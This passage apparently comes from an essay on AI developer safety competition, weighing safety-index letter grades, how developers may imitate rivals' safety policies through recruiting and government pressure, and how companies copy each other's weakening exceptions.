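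Ratings could make the findings easier to use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts give developers letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, the highest overall grade. Anthropic's underlying score was slightly higher, but the letter grades would have given an insurer little help in choosing the safer of the two. The index was more useful for showing that even the best developer was poorly prepared for the worst risks, since no company did better than a D for existential safety.

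The index also relies largely on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a developer can raise its grade by writing better documents. Los Angeles restaurants similarly raised their hygiene scores without clearly preventing illness. A grade based on METR's access to internal practice would be harder to manipulate, and buyers would find it easier to use than a long report.

### Do developers copy their rivals?

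Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the race to the top in more detail, and customers play only a small part in it. In his account, many of the people Anthropic hires come because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers or the media "sometimes" have a similar effect.

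This mechanism is plausible because AI researchers are scarce and understand safety much better than most buyers do. It could work even if no customer paid extra for a safer model. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and he has an interest in the conclusion. A rival's recruiters may also show interest in a practice that the company doesn't adopt.

The order in which developers published their safety policies is consistent with imitation. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at another summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce frameworks for severe risks. Several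 later frameworks, including Meta's and xAI's, appeared around the deadline set in Seoul, so those companies seem to have been responding more to governments than to Anthropic's sales.

The spread of embedded evaluators is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI announced its program a month after Anthropic's, but it may have started work before Anthropic's announcement, since a month is a short time to negotiate with four organizations. Amodei notes that a White House accord on advanced AI advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Both companies had disclosed break-ins that summer and had the same reasons to reassure regulators.

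Companies can copy each other's exceptions too. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its own promise to wait conditional on what competitors were doing. Anthropic might have made the change without OpenAI's example, but the two cases show that rivals' policies can become more alike by becoming weaker.

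A better test of imitation would be whether rivals copy a costly practice that one developer adopted when no government was asking for it. OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model could become an example if other developers start to do the same. Slowing down can't yet serve as a test because no leading developer has committed to doing it alone.
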